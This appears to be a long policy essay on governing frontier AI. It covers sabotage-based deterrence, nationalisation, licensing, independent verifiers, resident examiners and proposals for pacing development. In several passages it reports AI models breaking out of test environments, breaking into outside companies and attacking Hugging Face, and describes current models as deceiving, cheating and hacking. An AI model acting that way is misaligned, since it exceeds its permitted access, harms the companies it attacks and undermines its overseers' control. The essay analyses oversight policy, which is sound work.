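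Escalation is the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. The leading state could also raise q deliberately by promising massive retaliation, and in the example the rival would be deterred once q exceeded 0.18. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats escalation as a substantive downside of deterrence but agrees that a race raises the risk too. If waiting also carries a one-in-ten chance of the same war, sabotage becomes worthwhile even at q = 0.25, as the table's fifth row shows.

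The escalation ladder starts with cyberattacks to keep q low, and the last row partly supports that plan. A rival may reasonably try an attack that will probably fail if it is also very unlikely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of preemption, American action against Iran's nuclear programme, is weak evidence of how the ladder would work between the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

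The calculation so far shows when a rival would attack, but deterrence works only if the threat also makes the leading state stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might do so, but argue that the threat would still push it towards less alarming methods and force it to spend money on protection. Delaney estimates the probability of each step. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give the strategy about a 25% chance of working. The estimates are one analyst's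 judgements, but they show how a strategy that depends on three fairly likely steps can still be unlikely to work.

The strategy also makes conflicting demands on security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would need enough protection to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but not so much that rival states couldn't monitor and sabotage them. A country might protect the weights and leave power lines and buildings exposed, but its rivals would then have to use the physical attacks most likely to start a war. Mahmood's plan avoids this conflict by making vulnerability one-sided, with American projects secure from sabotage and foreign ones open to it. China would have little reason to accept that arrangement.

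Some RAND researchers would instead reduce the temptation to attack. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends a more resilient AI ecosystem, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. In the example, sabotage stops being worthwhile once its chance of success falls below 60%. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurance, which would lower p and L. Resilience is close to the hardening that Hendrycks and Khoja warn against. Hardening a project makes a rival less tempted to attack if it trusts the project's owner, but more afraid if it doesn't, so the assurances would probably have to come before the hardening.

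### Ball's case against nationalisation

In April 2026, after the announcement of Mythos, Dean Ball objected to a state takeover. He doubts that a Manhattan Project for AI could employ the foreign researchers on whom frontier laboratories rely, or raise capital around the world as easily as private companies do. Taxpayers would then have to pay for data centres, which could cost trillions of dollars, although many Americans already dislike the privately funded ones. He also fears that a government agency would restrict the dynamism that keeps America ahead.

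Ball's objection about staff seems to be his best. The original Manhattan Project employed émigré scientists and a British team, so a national project need not exclude foreigners. The recent record is less encouraging, since the government's June 2026 order to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees. China's behaviour also supports Ball. The Cairo Review finds that Beijing has far more power over its companies than Washington does but still prefers to steer them through procurement, computing and regulation. It fears that a nationalised laboratory would lose its best researchers and slow down.

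His point about public cost is weaker. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), Tooze cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion in 1990s dollars on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, or nearly $100 billion a year. Americans have therefore paid for a strategic technology on this scale before, though over decades and against an identifiable enemy. Data centres would need much of their money within a few years.

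The best reply to Ball is that a state can control frontier AI without owning it. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might control AI laboratories, suggests that Washington probably wants control only over matters such as cybersecurity, weapons development and keeping technology from China. It could take that control and leave civilian products mostly alone. Investors would keep paying for data centres, foreign researchers could stay in civilian work, and businesses could keep adopting AI. If this reply is right, Ball's argument defeats the case for confiscation and a single national project but is much weaker against emergency powers or a strategy like Mahmood's.

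State control without ownership works only if it stays narrow. The June 2026 order affected every customer of two models, although Anthropic remained a private company. The Cairo Review expects such interventions to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad. Control without ownership can therefore cause some of the losses that Ball expects from nationalisation, particularly when companies cannot predict what will trigger an order or how long it will last.

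## The case for licences and outside examiners

The third camp would leave frontier AI companies privately owned but would not let them make the final judgment on their own safety. Richards and Arrington argue for independent oversight because the most advanced systems have strategic value and because some models have broken out of their test environments. The strategic value gives outsiders a stake in how well a company controls its models. The breakouts suggest that a company may not know when its controls have failed.

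In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) describe how Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield argue that if either developer had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the break-ins or made the company disclose them. Brundage (2026), of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues more generally that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

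Freedman and Hadfield compare AI with industries where companies aren't the only judges of their own work. Boeing doesn't decide alone whether a new aircraft may fly, drug companies don't rule on their own trials, and public companies need outside auditors. The aircraft example also shows that this oversight can decay. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An outside examiner helps only if it stays independent and knows enough to disagree with the company.

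### Licences, verifiers and resident examiners

State licensing requires a developer to get a government agency's approval before releasing a model. Private verification requires each developer to hire a government-licensed expert organisation to judge its safety work. Resident examination places government employees inside the company to watch decisions as they happen.

Take a model that can find unreported flaws in a common operating system. A licensing agency would test the finished model and allow or refuse its release. A private verifier would ask whether the company's rules for such a model are good enough, and would report a few times a year. A resident examiner could be in the room when the company decides to switch off safeguards for an experiment. OpenAI had done this in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*

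Licensing has support in both parties. According to Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for developers to prove their models safe before release, as drug makers must do for the Food and Drug Administration. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make release conditional on evaluation by the Department of Energy, which could demand a model's weights and training data, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

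The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. That exception partly addresses Pethokoukis's concern about start-ups that cannot survive an unexplained delay.

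Ball opposes licensing as well as nationalisation. He argues that frontier AI poses such a broad range of risks that a single body could hardly deal with them all. He also expects the industry and anti-AI groups to put political pressure on any agency with so much power.

A licence need not cover every risk. The NSA review would look for serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could ignore copyright or bad medical advice. This answers Ball's point about scope fairly well, although even these fields require quite different experts. His point about pressure is harder to answer. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators have discussed letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. Courts could then correct an agency that was too strict, but a company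 has no reason to sue over an approval it got too easily.

Ball would rather have a network of private organisations inspect the largest developers and check whether their claims about safeguards are true. He names three that already exist: Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), Apollo Research and AVERI. He would also add a national transparency standard and more money for specialised government testing.

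### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would turn private verification into a legal duty. Its demands rise with the size of the developer:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
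- **Large frontier developers** also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They would publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it.
- **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also hire a licensed Independent Verification Organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework is good enough.

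The yearly audit and the IVO's assessment can have opposite results. If a company promises in its framework to test hacking skill every month, it passes the audit by doing so, even if the test is far too easy. The IVO would have to ask whether the test could reveal a dangerous model.

The bill gives IVOs a cost-benefit standard. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits but might enable an attack costing $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of attack, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the loss is $30 billion and it fails.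 Nobody can yet estimate such a chance to within a factor of three, so two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model. The standard also weighs customers' gains against bystanders' losses, so it would allow some of the harm to outsiders that weakens the commercial case.

An organisation that wants a licence would submit its proposed methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and show that it is independent of the industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the organisation had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the organisation had warned the developer and been ignored.

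King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, favours this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. Fathom, which Freedman runs and which promotes the IVO idea, expects competition among verifiers to improve their methods. But some of Ball's objection to licensing applies here too, since the Under Secretary must judge whether each applicant's methods are adequate for every kind of catastrophe. The bill lets the Under Secretary consult expert panels on particular risks and lets IVOs hire specialist subcontractors. That should help, but the government would still need people who can judge the methods.

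Suppose an IVO delivers a critical report on 1 March. It must send the report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. By 15 March the developer must tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has a week to give its opinion of the plan. By 31 March the developer must send the department a summary with that opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report.

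The consequences are weaker than the reporting rules. A developer that hires no IVO, refuses access or misses a report could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation, but the section on IVOs lists no fine for ignoring a recommendation. The department could require some corrections by regulation. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A developer with poor safeguards but no imminent catastrophic risk would mainly face bad publicity and pressure from officials.

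### Capture and the shortage of examiners

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer chooses its own verifier (IVO). Only a handful of companies are likely to meet the top threshold, so an IVO that lost one of them over a harsh report might lose much of its income. This would give every IVO an incentive to be lenient from its first report. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules and the Government Accountability Office's annual review of the market don't eliminate that incentive. The Under Secretary could reduce it further by assigning an IVO to each developer.

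The bill also shields IVOs from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would risk a claim for a billion-dollar disaster without some protection, but this much protection leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work, and that may come only after the disaster.

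Capture can also begin when legislators write the rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) offered a blueprint for federal regulation in June, and in September the company called for mandatory national requirements. AI Central argues that developers are responding to their own engineering failures by promoting rules that large firms can afford and makers of open-weight models can't. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds weaken this objection, because a company that spends less than $10 billion on AI over three years wouldn't need an IVO. Developers also did not get everything they wanted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry pushed back on the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft.

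AI Central also complains that the proposed audits don't address how developers build test environments, and the Hugging Face attack began in one. But an IVO's remit under the FRONTIER Act includes risks from a company's internal use of its models. It could therefore inspect a test environment, though whether it found the flaw would depend on its staff.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. Freedman and Hadfield reply that METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise, but lack a system that requires and pays for it.

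The number of developers supports their reply. If five companies met the top threshold, a report on each every six months would require only ten regular reports a year. But each report would cover biology, hacking, loss of control and the company's own security, and monitoring would continue between reports. The work may also become harder. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of AVERI, which supports compulsory audits, says it is becoming more difficult to understand why models do what they do.

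The bill's timetable could make a shortage worse at first. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on a client. If others are slow to qualify, the largest developers could all have to hire the same small organisation.

### The November framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, proposes placing government examiners inside the companies. It names no author or issuing organisation, and its issuer remains unidentified. Its claim to rest on "decades of national security expertise" is therefore little reason by itself to accept the proposals, which have to be judged on their merits.

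The framework would begin with a common hazard scale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months. Because several agencies would share the work, Ball's objection to a single body is weaker here.

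A team of federal examiners would then work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would check that safeguards match the risk and that the model weights are secure against theft. They would have no authority over business decisions or what models say about politics, which should reduce Huddleston and DeHaven's concern about speech under government ownership. But security is hard to separate from business decisions, since an examiner might find a safeguard inadequate a week before a launch.

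Resident examiners have an advantage over IVOs because they don't depend on the company for their pay. They can still come to see things as the company does, especially if they hope to work there later, and AI companies pay far more than the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each one may stay at the same plant to protect their objectivity. A similar rule for AI would also remove examiners just as they had learned how a company works, so it would require more examiners, and people who can do the job are already scarce.

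### How far the nuclear and biosafety analogies hold

The framework models its hazard scale on two existing ones. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far harm from an accident could spread. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, according to how dangerous an organism is, how it spreads and what a laboratory does with it. War on the Rocks (2025) also likens laboratories working towards AGI to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories, for which disclosure rules alone would be inadequate.

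The comparison is weakest on measurement. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and doctors have case records for most dangerous pathogens. But inspectors have to infer a model's ability from tests, and a new tool or better prompting can raise that ability after the tests. A model may also be very good at hacking and poor at biology, so a single overall level would mean too much protection for biology or too little for hacking. The agencies could avoid this by giving each model a separate level for each hazard.

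Another difference is that a nuclear plant or high-security laboratory protects the public by keeping dangerous material inside, whereas a company earns money from a model by letting millions of people use it. The model's safeguards must therefore work while some of those people try to defeat them. If the company publishes the weights, inspectors have no containment to examine.

The biosafety analogy works much better for a developer's internal precautions. A laboratory bases its precautions on the procedure as well as the organism, so an experiment that could spread a virus through the air calls for stronger containment. A developer could likewise require a more isolated network whenever it tests a model's hacking skill with the safeguards off. This part of the analogy is the most relevant to the July attack.

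The document overstates how firmly the government controls biology. The biosafety manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is advisory, although separate federal rules bind laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens. The document also overstates the gap in AI by claiming that there is no common standard of measurement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of twelve developers and found shared components, including capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The document is right that the levels themselves are not standardized, since each company still sets its own.

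Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests comparing AI models with the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents and research to become safe. On this view, nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and an official scale might give a false sense of precision. The framework's plan to test the levels against real incidents is a sensible response, but most of the incidents so far involve hacking, and the agencies would learn little from them about biological weapons.

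### Who pays when an examiner misses something

The framework's general language about consequences is broad, but its liability rules cover only AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. They would not help a hospital attacked by criminals using a commercial model. In military and intelligence work, according to the document, legal protections written for traditional weapons can shield AI companies. Under the rules, a contractor could face civil liability if it knowingly concealed a serious risk, recklessly disregarded a warning or misrepresented its system.

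In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes strict liability for advanced AI, which would cover the hospital. American courts already apply strict liability to activities such as blasting and handling nuclear waste, which stay dangerous however careful people are. Whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm, and the victim need not prove carelessness. Porcaro would hold the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly responsible. Judges would no longer need the standard for careful AI testing that Gertz and Kilcrease found missing. Victims would still have to trace an attack to a model, and damages could still exceed a company's assets. Strict liability could therefore give a company more reason to listen to an examiner, but it couldn't replace examiners for the largest disasters.

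### What companies have to do now

The White House Accord provides the least outside control of any arrangement here. Its six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to CNA, the White House said after a meeting on 3 December 2026 that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December. They also committed to setting minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the audits go to the companies' own boards, and that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions.

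States have gone further. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released the draft that built on it. As first drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, who would volunteer in return for some protection in court. AB 1405, another California proposal from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol on a public register. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that, according to AI Central, created the first state framework for independent AI auditing.

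The European Union gives the strongest powers to a public authority. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. In the table, the California entries follow the 2025 drafts, and a dash means no confirmed detail.

| Arrangement | Who is covered | Who picks the examiner | Who sees the findings | What follows a failure | In force? |
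|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered foundation models | Congress names the NSA | The NSA and the developer | Release generally waits for the recommended fixes | No, in House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, rules on IVOs | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The Commerce Department and the developer; the public sees a redacted copy | Recommended fixes; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | No, in House committees |
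| November framework | Developers of the most advanced models | The federal government | Federal examiners | Civil liability for concealment or recklessness in defence work | No, a proposal |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Each company | The company's board | No public sanction | Voluntary, with dates in December and January |
| Illinois SB 315 | Foundation-model developers | — | — | — | Legislature passed it by early June 2026 |
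| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developers that volunteer; AI auditors | The developer | AB 1405: the audited company | SB 813: loss of certification | Newsom signed two auditing bills in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the riskiest | The European Commission | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal | Yes, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

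Federal law could still displace the state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed keeping stronger state protections, which would make the federal rules a minimum. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups also ask for a federal minimum, along with compulsory independent audits and government-set standards.

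Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump has said that existing powers are adequate, which Reuters took to suggest that he wouldn't sign new rules. The Accord's first deadlines will pass long before any of these bills could take effect, and a company that misses a deadline won't have broken any law.

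## The case for slowing down by agreement between companies and states

Licences and audits check one developer at a time, but the fourth camp worries more about the speed of the whole field. It claims that AI's abilities are growing faster than the means to manage them, and that no company or state can slow down alone without losing ground to a rival. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment (making a system act as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

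Researchers can test what models can do, but they have no agreed measure of how fast safeguards improve. The evidence that safeguards are falling further behind capabilities therefore comes mostly from incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and from the judgement of people inside the companies. These people know the systems best, but many of them also have money at stake.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

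In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The launch-day list, as copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi.

The letter argues that society may need a way to gain time to develop security measures and oversight. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly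 vague. Such wording probably helped attract signatures, but it also allows someone to sign and later oppose an actual slowdown.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason is that progress has sped up since about the summer because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which he calls recursive self-improvement. His second is a fear that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and it depends on the agents' abilities improving quickly while their behaviour does not.

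His best argument concerns timing. People proposed a pause in 2023, and Amodei thinks it made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers would have something to study in the time gained. He believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

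1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so they would need the government's help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify what the other does.

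The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned part of this plan into principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei asks for laws to slow frontier AI") describes the proposed speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a much more capable model and using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block a model that passed a certain level of ability without a matching improvement in safety.

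Amodei still rejects a full pause. He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Someone who objects only to China getting ahead should accept a pause that China verifiably joins, but someone who also objects because of AI's benefits and the possibility of building it safely might still refuse.

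### Who agreed and who refused

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman's nor Musk's reply endorsed the whole plan.

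Musk later qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta's delay shows that a company will sometimes hold back a model without an agreement, but it gives little reason to expect rivals to do the same.

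President Trump refused outright. According to The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax", said that whoever wins at AI wins, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper responds by citing the economist George Stigler's view that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit.

The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) makes this argument about pacing. It also notes that Amodei was OpenAI's research director in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model over fears of fake news and spam that now look exaggerated. That episode is a good reason to ask for evidence. But the 2019 warning was about what people might do with a model, and by 2026 AI agents had already attacked real companies.

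Another objection concerns whoever would enforce the limit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, as Alberto recounts.

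### The race as a two-player game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players makes the choice that is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table applies this to two AI developers, A and B, which could be companies or states. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

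| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to slow, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed. A promise to slow doesn't help if neither can see whether the other is keeping it.

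Now suppose that they agree to slow and allow inspections. Let d be the chance that an inspection catches a secret race early enough for the other side to resume racing. A cheat gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, so its expected payoff is

d × 1 + (1 − d) × 4 = 4 − 3d

A side that keeps the agreement gets 3 as long as the other side keeps it too, so cheating leaves it worse off once d is above one third. The inspections don't have to be perfect. The only punishment is that the other side starts racing again, which is much less dangerous than the sabotage the second camp discusses.

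The reliability that inspections need rises quickly with the size of the prize. If the payoff from racing alone is 10 instead of 4, inspections must catch more than 78% of cheating. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. If the prize is that large, only very reliable inspections could support an agreement.

Some trust is still needed even then, because a side that keeps the agreement while the other cheats may get nothing. In the original table, if inspections catch half of all cheating, a government should keep the agreement only if it thinks the other side is at least 50% likely to keep it. If inspections catch 80%, that threshold falls to 12.5%. Better inspection can therefore make up for much of the trust that rivals lack.

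Fear of disaster also changes the choice. Suppose that any race, whether one side races or both do, brings a one-in-ten chance of an accident in which each side would lose 20 points. This lowers each side's expected score by 2 points in every outcome except the one in which both slow. Racing against a partner who slows now yields 2 points, less than the 3 from slowing together. Neither side wants to cheat any more, but each will still race if it expects the other to.

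The New Indian Express describes a more detailed version of this game, from a preprint by KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. It also includes the gap between the two sides and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. The newspaper uses this finding against Amodei, who spends three paragraphs on chip controls and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. The criticism is useful, although a two-player model simplifies a race among several companies and at least two governments.

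A government can solve the problem more easily among companies in its own country. If a regulator caught every violation and fined companies 2 points for racing, each company would do better to slow down whatever the other did. No authority could impose such a fine on the United States or China, so an agreement between them would have to rely on inspection and on each side's fear of restarting the race.

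### What an agreement would have to measure

Earlier arms agreements limited things the other side could see. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground, where nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that a satellite can count missiles but can't measure how fast AI improves itself. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

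The objection applies to satellites, but it applies less to an inspector inside the company, who could read records of which model did which work. An agreement could limit several things, and each limit would have its own weakness.

| What the agreement limits | How inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Sales records, power use, satellite images, site visits | Shows how much computing exists, not what it does |
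| Computing used to train a model | Developers' records, checked against their chips | Better methods achieve more with the same computing |
| A model's abilities | Tests that both sides accept | The model already exists when the tests begin |
| Use of a model to build the next one | Evaluators inside the company, records of the model's work | Safety research and capability research overlap |

Amodei concedes that developers may find ways around limits on inputs. Diario TI reports that he prefers capability thresholds to computing caps but leaves the values to a qualified agency. Capability thresholds address the danger more directly but are harder to check, so negotiators would probably have to combine the two, using computing caps to decide where to inspect.

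Under a 60-day wait, if a company finished training a model on 1 March, an evaluator would check that nobody used it to develop the next one before 30 April. In March, the safety team might have the model write a program that detects when other models cheat on tests, and in May the company might use that program to train a better successor. Someone would have to decide whether the March work was safety research or a head start. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic makes that decision itself in its 14-day trial of the rule, and that outsiders never saw the original start date of the training run Anthropic says it postponed.

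Embedded evaluators could settle such questions within one country, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But thezvi finds that the companies have not provided the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. The problem would be much worse between rival states. A Chinese inspector with an employee's access to Anthropic would see the methods that the United States tries to keep from China, and Beijing would have the same concern about an American inspector.

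Outsiders can find most large data centres and estimate their power use, and an invited evaluator can check a company's records. The tools for showing a distrustful foreign government what a data centre is computing, without revealing secrets, still need work. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists faster development of such tools among its priorities, and the employees' letter contains much the same request. An agreement made now could cover visible construction, published tests and reports of accidents, but a cross-border limit on self-improvement would depend largely on each country's promise to comply.

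Inspectors also have to be quick. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An inspection that took eight months to discover a secret race could come too late. If that estimate is right, he also needs China's cooperation, because the extra year or two he wants would use up the whole American lead if only American companies slowed down. thezvi believes the lead is larger, which would allow more time to act alone.

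### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

At their summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping took the smaller step of agreeing to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry was more reserved, saying that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

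The US and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bill recounts both events in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* and proposes building on them with quarterly meetings in a neutral country, limited to risks that threaten both sides.

It is still unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that work had begun "by establishing a new dialogue". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, and said they were still setting up the incident channel. His remarks confirm that the dialogue exists, but not that officials had met.

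The channel also lacked basic rules when the leaders announced it. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government first needs its own companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments must then agree on how serious an incident has to be to qualify, and assign technical staff to handle the messages.

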